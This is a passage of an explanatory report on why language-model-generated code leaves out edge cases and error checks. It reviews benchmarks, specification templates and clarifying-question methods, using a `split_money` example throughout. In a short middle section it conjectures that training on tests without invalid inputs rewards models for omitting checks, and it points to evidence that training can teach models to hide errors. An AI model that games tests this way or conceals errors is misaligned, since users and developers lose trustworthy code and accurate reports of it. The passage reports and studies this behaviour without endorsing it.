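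Reasoning before answering can reduce this weakness, though. When GPT-5.1 had to write such a list itself without reasoning first, it scored 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.93 when it judged the words one at a time. With reasoning, both scores rose to about 0.98. Claude Opus 4.8 improved in a similar way. A model that can reason through the candidates can find what belongs on a list if it has a clear rule and can see all the candidates.

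A model writing `split_money` from a one-line request has neither. This also limits how far the results of AbsenceBench and the clinical study apply to code, because both gave the model a complete source to compare with. The model has no document in which it could look up zero recipients and see that its draft left them out. Fu and colleagues expect realistic omissions to be harder to find than theirs, which is plausible. But omissions in code could be easier to find in one respect, because a programmer doesn't need a source text to know that a whole number can be zero or negative, and models have the same general knowledge.

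Chen and colleagues' results on code suggest that models can use this knowledge when the task calls for it. The researchers asked models to write tests for HumanEval+ tasks, and most of the mistakes were in the expected results. After the researchers replaced those with the output of a correct solution, the surviving sets of tests still caught at least 94% of the wrong programs, so the models had evidently chosen inputs that expose bugs. This is evidence against the idea that models can't think of unusual cases, although HumanEval+ does not show how well they would do with invalid inputs.

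### Common tests leave out invalid inputs

HumanEval+ doesn't test how programs handle invalid inputs because its designers removed those inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced the benchmark, which raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. The researchers also wrote preconditions for the tasks, such as `assert n > 0`, and discarded any generated input that violated them. They reasoned that such inputs can lead to undefined behaviour, which would be an unreasonable basis for judging a program. This follows the same principle as MIT's contract.

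Later benchmarks have used similar filters. *COFFE* (2025), which measures how fast generated code runs, uses contracts to stop a test early if its input is invalid. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) runs each input through many solutions already known to be correct and discards the input if more than 5% of the results are inconsistent. For example, if half of the accepted solutions returned an empty list for `split_money(10, 0)` and the other half raised an error, the filter would discard that input. These filters make the tests fairer, but they also remove cases where the specification doesn't define the correct behavior.

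*ContractEval* takes 364 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and adds tests that violate their preconditions. With standard prompts, five open models solved 75% to 82% of the tasks by the usual measure, but their contract satisfaction rate was 0%. A model can therefore earn a respectable score on these benchmarks without rejecting invalid inputs.

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, one common method, a model writes many programs and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that pass. If every test input is valid, a correct check on n can't earn extra reward, but a faulty check can lose reward, for instance by rejecting a legal total of zero. If each check has even a small chance of rejecting a valid input, the safest policy under such tests is to write no checks.

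That argument is still conjecture. Leading developers don't publish the tests they train on, so outsiders can't tell how many contain invalid inputs. The 0% in *ContractEval* doesn't settle the matter either, because a model would also leave out the checks if the standard prompts never asked for them. The theory has trouble with the `split_money` draft as well, which does contain a check on n, if a faulty one. (A later section takes up the evidence that training can teach models to hide errors.)

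The closest experiment shows only that gaps in a grader can affect the model trained with it. Chen and colleagues trained models with model-written answer lists, which mostly erred by leaving out acceptable answers, so the grader rejected some correct ones. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with complete lists, and the drop appeared in all six pairs of training runs. A direct test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without invalid inputs in their coding tests, but nobody seems to have done this.

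### What should help under each explanation

If people leave cases out because they can't recall them unprompted, they need a reminder before they write the request. A short list could cover both the inputs to consider, such as zero, negative, empty and missing values, and the operations that can fail. This should improve the request whichever model receives it.

If the incomplete request is the main cause, stating a rule should be enough to make the model include the check. The Claude Sonnet experiment supports this, but it was tiny. A larger one would state every rule in the requests and count the checks that models still leave out, because incomplete requests could not explain those omissions.

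The work on absence predicts that a general instruction to "handle all edge cases" will help little, and that separate questions about named cases will help more. These questions have to come from outside the finished code, such as from the input types, a standard checklist or someone who knows the business. Extra reasoning should also help, at least where a clear rule covers the case.

If the cause lies in training, model developers would need to add invalid inputs to their training tests and state the expected result for each, because otherwise the tests would reward guessing. Until then, asking for the checks in the prompt might work, but the model would probably omit them whenever the prompt didn't mention them. A team that can't retrain its model can add the same tests to its own project, where `split_money(10, 0)` would fail visibly.

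## Writing the cases into the specification

The most direct remedy is to list each unusual case and its required result before asking for code. The small Claude Sonnet experiment suggested that a model adds a check once the request calls for it. If so, the list should prevent many omissions. Writing it also makes the requester think about the cases, which may help as much as giving the list to the model.

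### An experiment with three levels of detail

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 72 people who had taken a course in requirements engineering (working out and recording what software must do). Each participant wrote one Python function with the free version of ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Half wrote a function that suggests start times for a meeting, given the day's other events, and the rest wrote one that decides whether a limited supply of resources can satisfy a set of requests. Both task descriptions left a good deal unspecified. The meeting task, for example, mentioned "typical working hours" without giving them.

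Everyone on a task received the same description. The three groups of 24 differed in what they had to write before prompting the model:

- The group with no specification could start prompting at once.
- The short-template group wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria, which are the conditions for accepting the finished function.
- The long-template group wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints, and also functional requirements (what the function does), invariants (statements that must hold in every valid run), negative requirements (what it must never do), edge cases, and tie-breaking rules for choosing between valid answers.

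Participants then wrote the function and at least five tests, and predicted how well their code would do on tests they couldn't see. The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each submission.

| | No specification | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Edge-case tests failed | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
| Invariant tests failed | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
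| Constraint tests failed | 76.49% | 71.06% | 51.36% |
| Tests failed through unsupported assumptions | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
| Submissions that passed every test | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. The short template made practically no difference to edge-case failures. The long one, which had a heading for edge cases, cut those failures by about a third and failures on invariants by two thirds.

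### How far to trust the result

Even with the long template, the average submission failed a third of the tests. The tests may be part of the reason, because Onagh and Nayebi based them on "plausible domain rules" as well as the task descriptions. If they wrote the tests for a nine-to-five working day, a participant who specified eight to six would fail some of them even if the code followed the specification exactly. The researchers also sorted the tests into categories such as constraints, invariants and edge cases, which match headings in the long template, so that template directed participants to what the tests measured.

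In a direct comparison of the three averages, differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task, the long template reduced expected failures to an estimated 0.48 times their level without a specification (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93). The p-value for this reduction was 0.029, but it rose to 0.205 after a Holm correction for the number of comparisons, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

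The second analysis seems unusually imprecise, though. The published averages and test statistic imply a standard deviation of about five tests within a group. With 24 people in each group, that puts the reduction somewhere between 7 and 13 tests, while the interval from the adjusted model runs from 1.5 to 16. So the long template probably did help, even though the corrected result is not significant.

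Onagh and Nayebi also looked at which elements of a specification were associated with passing tests. The odds here are the number of tests passed divided by the number failed. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high when the specification contained the element.

| Element in the specification | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Functional requirements | 2.80 |
| Invariants | 2.62 |
| Negative requirements | 2.62 |
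| Tie-breaking rules | 1.99 |
| Exception handling | 1.48 |
| Constraints | 1.36 (not significant) |
| Acceptance criteria | 0.37 |

The ratios mostly reflect the difference between the two templates, so they are weak evidence that people should write invariants first and worry less about exceptions. With the long template, participants passed 21.62 tests on average and failed 11.38, which gives odds of 1.90, compared with 0.68 for the short template. The ratio of these odds is 2.80, the same as the ratio for functional requirements, which had a heading only in the long template. Invariants and negative requirements also had headings only there, and those two have identical ratios, as they would if the same people wrote both. Acceptance criteria had a heading only in the short template, which explains their low ratio more simply than Onagh and Nayebi's suggestion that these criteria appear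 more often in harder specifications.

Neither template had a heading for exception handling, so its odds ratio of 1.48 may depend more on what individuals chose to write. People who mentioned exception handling were 6 percentage points more likely to have an edge-case failure than people who didn't. The researchers recorded only whether a specification mentioned exceptions, so a line such as "handle errors properly" would count as much as a precise rule. They give no odds ratio for listing edge cases, so the experiment can't show how much the edge-case heading contributed by itself.

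Participants also didn't include everything they had specified in their prompts. Those with the long template referred to 60% of their specified items, and those with the short template to 45%. Onagh and Nayebi therefore attribute the improvement to the whole process of writing a specification, including the thinking, and not to the wording alone. Someone who has a model write the specification may not get the same benefit, because they haven't done that thinking.

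In a second phase, the researchers added a requirement to each task, such as no meetings starting after 15:00 on Fridays. Eight of the 72 revised submissions then failed tests they had passed before: two with no specification, two with the short template and four with the long one. The submissions with the long template or no specification failed about one of these tests each, while the two with the short template failed between four and five each. These numbers are too small to show whether a detailed specification makes later changes safer.

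### What participants expected of their code

People with no specification overestimated their results by 22.78 percentage points on average, while people with the long template underestimated theirs by 22.20 points. Those with the long template wrote better programs but expected them to do worse. On the study's five-point scale, the average result rose from 2.13 to 3.71, while the average prediction fell from 3.38 to 2.67. Most of the shift from overestimating to underestimating therefore came from the better programs.

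The short-template group's estimates were the closest at first, averaging 5.65 points too high, although large overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. After the new requirement, the group underestimated its results by 17.43 points.

For a function that handles money, too much doubt is usually less harmful than too much confidence. An overconfident author may put a faulty `split_money` into use, whereas a doubtful author spends an extra half hour checking code that is correct. But the participants had no chance to act on their doubts, so it isn't clear that they would have looked in the right places, and distrusting all of the code equally doesn't help someone find the fault.

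### An older aid to memory

Even with a heading that reads "Edge cases", the writer still has to think of them. In *Eliminating exception handling errors with dependability cases*, Maxion and Olszewski (2000) suspected that people miss cases because they fail to recall them. Their remedy, the dependability case, gives a software designer a taxonomy of things that can go wrong and memory aids for working through it. They adapted it from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

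*Exception Handling Fishbone Diagram* (2013), a post on a blog about embedded software, reproduces the taxonomy from an earlier paper by the same researchers. It has eight main branches, and the post suggests remembering them by the word CHILDREN:

- **C**omputational problems
- **H**ardware problems
- **I**nput, output and file problems
- **L**ibrary function problems
- **D**ata input problems
- **R**eturn value problems
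- **E**xternal user or client problems
- **N**ull pointer or memory problems

Working through this list for `split_money` takes a minute or two. "Computational" covers division by zero, "data input" covers a negative total and a fractional number of people, and "null" covers a missing total. Under "return value", the writer considers what a caller would do with an empty list. The function uses no files and controls no hardware, so the writer can skip those branches. The taxonomy covers only things that go wrong, so it leaves out legal inputs such as a total of zero, which still need a correct answer. To catch these, the writer also has to go through the smallest and largest legal value of each input.

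In controlled experiments, Maxion and Olszewski compared three ways of covering more exceptions: dependability cases, group collaboration, and N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently. All three made programs more robust than those of the control groups. Dependability cases offered the best balance of cost and effectiveness, though not necessarily the largest improvement. One person can use a checklist alone, whereas the other two methods need several people.

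The programmers in those experiments wrote the code themselves. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with people who write only the request and have a model write the code. The checklist should still help them, since they have to recall the same conditions, but they would also have to turn each condition into a rule the model can follow.

### What current tools prescribe

Several companies now offer tools for spec-driven development, in which a developer and a coding agent agree on a written specification before the agent writes any code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all added since the start of 2025. One of the most common tools is Spec Kit, GitHub's open-source toolkit. As GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* describes it, the agent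 turns a short description into a specification, then a technical plan, a list of tasks and finally code. The developer checks the result of each phase, partly to find edge cases the agent has missed.

Spec Kit's template has a section for edge cases. In Co-op Cloud's *spec template*, a copy from a project that uses the toolkit, the section contains two questions: "What happens when [boundary condition]?" and "How does system handle [error scenario]?" The writer has to replace the words in brackets, and the template lists no conditions to choose from. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of such templates in general, that they show where information belongs but not how much is enough.

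Microsoft's *Write an effective spec.md file*, a training page for Spec Kit, gives better examples. It uses a document upload feature, and most of the edge cases state a condition and its result. If a user starts a sixth upload while five are running, the sixth must wait. If a file's name ends in ".pdf" but the file isn't a PDF, the system must reject it. Microsoft also advises developers to specify what happens when an operation fails, including the wording of the error message.

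The toolkit's `clarify` command looks for gaps in a draft specification. According to Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation, the command makes the agent rate it as clear, partial or missing in eight categories, one of which is "Edge Cases & Failure Handling". The agent then asks the user at most five questions, one at a time, each with a recommended answer, and adds the replies to the specification. It chooses the questions by multiplying the likely impact of the answer by the uncertainty about it.

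With so few questions, small cases may never come up. The ranking favours decisions that affect the structure of the program, such as the choice of database, so a question about zero recipients in one function would probably rank low. The prompts under the edge-case category mention negative scenarios, rate limits and conflicts between simultaneous edits, but not zero or empty inputs. A user can run the command again or tell it to concentrate on edge cases and error handling, but this helps only if the user already suspects a gap there. Mintlify also advises accepting the recommended answers unless there are specific constraints, but a recommendation about refunds in `split_money` would only be a guess.

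Nobody appears to have measured whether the edge-case section or the `clarify` command reduces the number of missing cases. GitHub's post reports no measurements, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the evidence for spec-driven development comes largely from the companies and people who make the tools. In their interviews with 21 practitioners and the Reddit discussions they read, users described more reliable agents but also more time spent on planning and review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month trial of Spec Kit by 14 engineers in three teams, which was expressly not a controlled experiment. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports a controlled comparison with 840 generated programs, but it is about whether agents should cite a requirement for each line of code.

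The most relevant figures from real projects come from Claudino and colleagues, who scored the specifications of 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, including completeness. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (recorded changes to the code) in the best-scoring third and 20.4% in the worst-scoring third. The better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, though, compared with 3 for the others. Larger teams might write better specifications and also produce fewer bugs for unrelated reasons. Results for bugs relative to code size were mixed, and Claudino and colleagues treat the whole comparison as a source of hypotheses.

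Onagh and Nayebi's experiment is therefore the closest thing to a test of these templates. It supports a long template over a short one, but a developer can't use it to decide which sections to keep.

### The rules for `split_money`

A useful rule states both a condition on the inputs and the result the function must produce when that condition holds. "Handle invalid input" specifies neither. A practitioner interviewed by Claudino and colleagues recommended writing "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

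Haeri and Ghelichi's five rules are a good start for `split_money`, but they leave the reader to infer that the list must have n entries and that each entry must be a whole number of cents. Taken literally, the rules would allow ten cents to be split into three parts of 3.33… cents, since these are equal and add up to ten. The specification below adds both requirements. In the table, "valid inputs" means that both inputs are Python integers, `total_cents` is at least 0 and `n` is at least 1.

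| Rule | Input condition | Required result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid inputs | must return a list of exactly `n` integers | three entries for `(10, 3)` |
| 2 | valid inputs | the entries must add up to `total_cents` | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| 3 | valid inputs | no two entries may differ by more than 1 | not `[8, 1, 1]` |
| 4 | valid inputs, with cents left over | the larger entries must come first | `[4, 3, 3]`, not `[3, 3, 4]` |
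| 5 | `total_cents` is 0, `n` is at least 1 | must return `n` zeros | `(0, 3)` gives `[0, 0, 0]` |
| 6 | `total_cents` is at least 1 but less than `n` | must give one cent each to the first recipients and 0 to the rest | `(2, 3)` gives `[1, 1, 0]` |
| 7 | `n` is below 1 | must raise `ValueError` | `(10, 0)` and `(10, -2)` |
| 8 | `total_cents` is below 0 | must raise `ValueError` | `(-10, 3)` |
| 9 | either input is not an integer | no promise, and callers must not do this | `(10, 2.5)`, `(10, 2.0)`, `(None, 3)` |

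The first four rules allow exactly one correct answer for each valid input. Suppose the smaller parts are q cents each and k of the n parts are one cent larger, with k less than n. Then the total is n × q + k, so q must be the total divided by n, rounded down, and k must be the remainder. Rule 4 then determines the order of the parts.

Rules 5 and 6 add nothing to this logically, but their examples make it easy to spot a check that wrongly rejects small totals.

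The writer should also look for gaps and overlaps between the conditions. Any two integers are either valid inputs or fall under rule 7 or rule 8. The call `split_money(-10, 0)` falls under both rules, which is fine because each requires a `ValueError`. If rule 7 required an empty list instead, the specification would need to state which rule takes priority. Rule 9 covers everything that isn't an integer, so a caller who gets 2.0 recipients from a spreadsheet must convert the number first.

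Naming the exception matters because handlers catch errors by type. If rule 7 required only "an error", code with no check would satisfy it at zero, where Python raises `ZeroDivisionError`, but violate it at −2. The two examples in the table show this difference, and each can later become a test.

An invariant can expose a case that nobody listed. If the specification had no rule 7 but stated that the parts must always add up to the total, the empty list for `split_money(10, 0)` would be wrong. One such statement applies to every input, which may be why the long template did more for invariants than for edge cases in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment. But the invariant wouldn't specify what the function should do instead, and it wouldn't catch the badly divided refund, whose parts do add up to the total. Rule 8 is needed to catch that refund. It follows Haeri and Ghelichi in rejecting negative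 totals, which a shop that sends refunds through the function might not want.

### When the effort is not worth it

Writing the rules takes little time for a small function. Haeri and Ghelichi needed 38 rules for their eight main tasks, an average of just under five each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the rules from the requests alone, a person would have had to add or correct only five, including one for `split_money`, and all five covered errors or boundaries. For `clamp`, a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit, the model wrote a rule for equal limits but none for a lower limit above the upper one.

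Someone with time to write only a few rules should start with the ones about errors. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments, tests based on a single validation rule caught 70% of the bugs in the drafts, while tests based on a single rule about ordinary behaviour caught none.

Some functions have hardly any edge cases to write down. Haeri and Ghelichi found no bugs in 45 valid drafts for eight tasks whose difficulty lay in the algorithm, so extra rules had nothing to prevent. They consider the method a poor fit for tasks with no edge cases or no agreed specification. A script that its author will run once, on data they have already looked at, probably doesn't need the rules either, because the author will see the error if it crashes and can fix it.

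Unnecessary rules can also do harm. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which unneeded requirements in coding agents' instruction files lowered the agents' success rate and made them use more tokens. A developer should therefore use a checklist such as CHILDREN to find the relevant cases and include only those in the request. Rules also need upkeep, since Agarwal and colleagues found that specifications with implementation details tend to go out of date. They also found that practitioners write specifications selectively, mainly for new features.

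A case is harder to specify when the writer knows it exists but not what the function should do. If nobody has decided whether refunds pass through `split_money`, writing rule 8 turns a guess into a requirement, and the model will follow it like the others. It is better to list the negative total as an open question until someone who knows the accounts can answer it.

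## Having the model find the gaps and ask

A refund can make a total negative, but the person writing a request can list that case as an open question only if they think of it. If they don't, the model can sometimes raise it, though it seldom does so unprompted. Researchers have tried to change this by comparing several programs written for the same request, telling or training the model to ask, and having it work through the request in small steps.

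### Asking where sampled programs disagree

A model writes a somewhat different program each time it receives the same request. If the request is clear, the programs should behave alike even when the code looks different. If the request leaves something open, they may behave differently, and the difference points to the gap. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built a tool on this idea. It has four steps:

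1. The model writes some test inputs, with an instruction to include difficult ones and corner cases. The tool makes more by changing these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a whole number or subtracting 1 from it.
2. The model writes several programs, and the tool runs them all on the same inputs.
3. If any outputs differ, the tool groups the programs by output and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.
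4. The tool adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

Suppose a model writes ten versions of `split_money` from the one-line request. One of the test inputs is `(10, 1)`, and subtracting 1 from the second number gives `(10, 0)`. The ten (invented) versions do the following:

| Result of `split_money(10, 0)` | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| returns an empty list | 6 |
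| raises `ValueError` | 3 |
| crashes with `ZeroDivisionError` | 1 |

The model compares one version from each group and might ask, "If there are no people to pay, should the function return an empty list or raise an error?" The tool doesn't take a vote, which is just as well, because the six versions in the majority break Haeri and Ghelichi's rules. (TiCoder, which a later section describes, uses disagreements like this to choose tests.)

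Mu and colleagues tried the tool with GPT-4 on 427 short Python exercises. It flagged 140 of them as unclear and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten participants answered the questions, and the share of correct programs rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. GPT-Engineer, an earlier tool that asks questions even when the request is clear, reached 73.77%.

The participants could see tests with the expected results while they answered, so real users might help less. The gain also wasn't specific to edge cases. On an extended set of tests for the same exercises, which had many more edge cases, the share of correct programs rose from 51.52% to 60.19%. The extended tests lowered the success rate by about 19 points before the questions and 21 points after them. Perhaps the tests the participants saw didn't cover the extra cases, so they could only guess at the answers.

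### When every version leaves out the same check

The method works only if at least one version behaves differently from the others. Suppose all ten versions of `split_money` lack a check for negative totals and use the same arithmetic. They all return `[-3, -3, -4]` for `(-10, 3)`. Because the outputs match, the tool classifies the request as unambiguous on this point and doesn't ask about refunds. If the outputs match on every other input too, it returns one of the ten versions as the final program.

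If we treat the versions as independent and the model includes a particular check with probability p, the chance that all ten versions omit it is (1 − p)^10. That chance is about 11% for a check the model writes in one program out of five, and about 60% for a check it writes in one out of twenty. So the tool is least likely to ask about the checks that the model most often omits.

The tool can also miss a gap because no test input reaches it. Mu and colleagues use a model to write the first inputs partly because it tends to produce valid ones, but the inputs that matter here may be invalid. The tool may also ask about something the request already settled, because outputs can differ when one version has a bug.

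*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that unclear requirements make programs vary more, both between models and between attempts by one model, and it recommends treating such differences as a warning. Mixing models should help when they tend to omit different cases. But Haeri and Ghelichi found omissions in every model they tried, so some gaps would probably still be missed. No one seems to have measured how many gaps this method misses because all the programs agree.

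### How often models ask the right question

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice gaps without such a tool. They took programming problems with complete descriptions and deleted a little necessary information from each. This gave 419 tasks, of which 199 had one gap, 169 had two and 51 had three. For each gap, two doctoral students wrote a key question that would recover the missing information. They sorted the gaps into ten types, including "Edge Cases", with the example question "What should be returned when no valid solution exists?"

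At each turn, the model had to either ask one question or write the program. A second model checked whether the question matched a key question and, if so, supplied the answer. Otherwise, the reply was that nothing was ambiguous there, even if the question was sensible but the students hadn't anticipated it.

The main score rewards key questions and gives more credit for asking them early:

score = [h₁/log₂(2) + h₂/log₂(3) + … + hₙ/log₂(n + 1)] / [the same sum for an ideal model]

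Here n is the number of questions the model asked, and hᵢ is 1 if question i matches a new key question and 0 if it doesn't. A match is worth 1 on the first question, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The ideal model asks a new key question every time until it has asked them all or has used n questions.

Suppose the `split_money` task omits the rules for n below 1 and for negative totals. A model that first asks whether the result should be a list, then asks about n, and then writes the program scores 0.63/(1 + 0.63), or 0.39. A model that asks only about n before writing the program scores a perfect 1/1, even though it never asked about negative totals. This is because the formula compares it with an ideal model that also asked only one question.

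| Model | Questions per task | Key-question score | Correct programs after asking | Correct programs with the full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

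The tasks had 1.65 gaps on average, and most of the models asked too few questions to cover them. Gemini asked enough, but many of its questions were not about the gaps. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length before replying, it asked slightly fewer questions and its score stayed the same.

How often the models asked also depended on the type of gap. Three of them asked every key question about numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print, but none asked more than 12.5% of the key questions about comparison rules, such as how to break ties. A question about who gets the odd cent in `split_money` is more like one about comparison rules than one about precision.

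One of the failures shows how a gap can lead to a runtime exception. The task describes a stack of 100 cards, each with the number 0 on it. The program must either put a new card on top or remove the top card and print its number. Given the full description, the model started with a list of 100 zeros and wrote a correct program. When Fang and colleagues deleted a sentence stating that the stack always has at least one card, the model asked no questions and started with an empty list, so the program crashes if the first instruction is to remove a card.

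The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the shortened text still mentioned the 100 cards and limited the program to 100 instructions. A careful reader could have worked out from this that the stack never runs out too early, so the model needed to read the text properly more than it needed to ask a question.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models do, particularly when they are instructed to ask.

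### Telling an agent to ask before it builds

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks are based on software projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and some files, with instructions to clear up the important details before it builds anything. Another model plays the client and knows the full requirements. Once the agent has finished asking, it builds the software in one run and, in a separate run, answers questions about what the client wants (512 in total, about five per task).

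GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models on both measures, scoring 87.5% on the questions and completing 67% of the projects. The first figure is an average that gives half credit for incomplete answers, while the second counts a project only if it passes every test. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't give the share of requirements that the model understood but failed to build. If each of five requirements independently had an 88.5% chance of passing, all five would pass only 54% of the time.

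That 88.5% is the share of individual requirements for which GPT-6 Astra's software passed the tests, higher than the corresponding 79.0% for fully correct answers. Neither result can be compared with the 0.30 in *ClarifyCodeBench*, which measures whether a model asks particular questions. In SWE-Clar, an agent can also earn marks by working out a requirement from the files.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, completed 6% of the projects without contact with the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. The agents stopped asking too soon, which is consistent with the gap between 49% and 75%. In typical conversations, they obtained complete information on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

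The timing of the questions also mattered. Luna completed 49% of the projects when it had to finish asking before it built the software, and 26% when it could keep asking while it built. A second model's completion rate fell from 39% to 13%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, which is plausible but untested.

An agent can also learn a rule and then fail to follow it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should raise a `ValueError`, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its program began by converting its input into a list, so an invalid empty dictionary became a valid empty list, and the program returned empty results without an error. A test for that input caught the mistake, which further questions would not have prevented.

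The value of a question also depends on who answers it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, gave six models 341 very short requests for games, small apps and websites. A simulated user answered the models' questions from a document that listed an average of 193 requirements per request, using one of three styles based on real conversations with coding agents. On average, 45% of the models' questions clarified at least one requirement when the user was a precise expert, but only 18% did when the user was vague. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the expert but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague user, getting little information from each round.

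Even so, the conversations improved the code. Each score in this table averages results over the three kinds of user where the model asked questions:

| What GPT-5.6 Sol worked from | Games | Small apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| the short request | 0.012 | 0.451 | 0.271 |
| a requirements document it wrote without asking | 0.273 | 0.543 | 0.384 |
| a requirements document it wrote after asking | 0.418 | 0.943 | 0.659 |

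In the second row, writing out the requirements improved the code even when the model had to guess at them, which is useful for anyone who can't reach the user. The third row may overstate how much questions help in practice, because the simulated user always had a complete document to consult. A real person who has never thought about zero recipients has no answer ready and must decide on one.

### Training a model to ask

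Developers can also train a model specifically to ask clarifying questions. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) combined two small models that they had trained on artificial examples, one to detect unclear requests and one to write questions about them. Student programmers compared the second model's questions from before and after training, and found the trained model's questions more precise in 68% of cases.

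Their main example also shows an assistant asking about a gap and then filling it with a guess. A developer asks for a function that fetches a user's data from an online service. The assistant asks which data to return and what should happen if the request to the service fails. The developer answers only the first question. The assistant then treats the request as clear and writes code that catches the failure, logs it and returns an object containing an error message. A program that doesn't check for that message will continue with a user who has no name or email address.

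Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about incomplete bug reports. Training rewarded its questions for four properties, all weighted equally:

- The report doesn't already contain the answer.
- The questions differ from one another and from those about other reports.
- The user can probably answer them.
- They concern the kinds of information that most affect whether a coding agent fixes the bug.

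The researchers then measured how often an agent fixed the bug in 250 cases. A simulated user answered the questions from the full report.

| Help given to the agent | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.4% | 0 |
| questions from GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| questions from CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Without the reward for questions the user can answer, its score fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. But even with all four rewards, the full report contained the answer to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions.

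A model trained this way might not ask the right questions about a new function. For bug reports, the training gave the most weight to error messages and much less to the behaviour the user expects. A new function has no error messages yet, and the expected behaviour in unusual cases is what the request leaves out.

### Searching the text step by step

Listing everything a text leaves open is a vague task, and the work on absence in an earlier section suggests that models do better with narrow questions. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the search into a series of such questions. It studies the standards for 5G mobile networks, which describe how equipment from different companies exchanges messages.

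Their method, SpecLens, treats each piece of equipment as a state machine. The machine is in some state, such as "connected", and when a message arrives, a rule determines its next state and its reply. For each state and message, the standard should allow exactly one outcome. If no rule applies, the standard has a gap. If it allows two or more outcomes, it has a fork. The search then goes as follows:

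1. Collect the text about one procedure, along with every clause it refers to.
2. Ask the model about single steps: is it clear whether a rule applies to this message, and what happens afterwards? Then ask separately about sequences: which event comes first, and must the process ever finish? For each problem, the model has to cite the text and describe how the situation could arise.
3. Have it classify each problem as a gap or a fork.
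4. Have it write two to four behaviours that the text would allow. An ordinary program compares them and drops the problem if they all have the same visible effect.
5. Design a test that would distinguish the remaining behaviours.
6. Repeat the search from scratch, without showing the model its earlier findings, until two runs in a row produce at least 80% duplicates.

In one comparison, Dang and colleagues ran this procedure with the weakest of three GPT-5.4 models and gave the strongest a simple instruction to list the problems. Depending on the judge, 50% or 60% of the weakest model's findings involved several steps, compared with about a third of the strongest model's. These percentages don't measure what fraction of the gaps either method found, because nobody knows how many gaps the standards contain. Part of the difference also comes from the design of SpecLens, which has a separate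 stage for problems that involve several steps.

Other results support the method better. Two experts reading the standard, or the researchers comparing the code of two real implementations, confirmed 185 of one model's 197 findings. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 searched whole standards in their own way, only 46% of their 530 findings were genuine. In more than a third, they had mistaken intentional freedom in the standard for an oversight.

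Some of the gaps had serious consequences. One message tells a base station to end some of a phone's data sessions, and the standard has no rule for when one of those sessions has already ended. One implementation skips that session and ends the rest, while the other rejects the message and disconnects the phone completely.

The same test works for a single function, although Dang and colleagues didn't apply it to one. Instead of states and messages, we list kinds of input and ask which results the request allows. For "split a money total into n near-equal parts", assuming whole cents and the smallest possible differences, this gives:

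| Call | Results the request allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `split_money(9, 3)` | only `[3, 3, 3]` | settled |
| `split_money(10, 3)` | `[4, 3, 3]`, `[3, 4, 3]` or `[3, 3, 4]` | fork |
| `split_money(10, 0)` | no rule applies | gap |
| `split_money(-10, 3)` | unclear whether the rule covers refunds | gap or fork |

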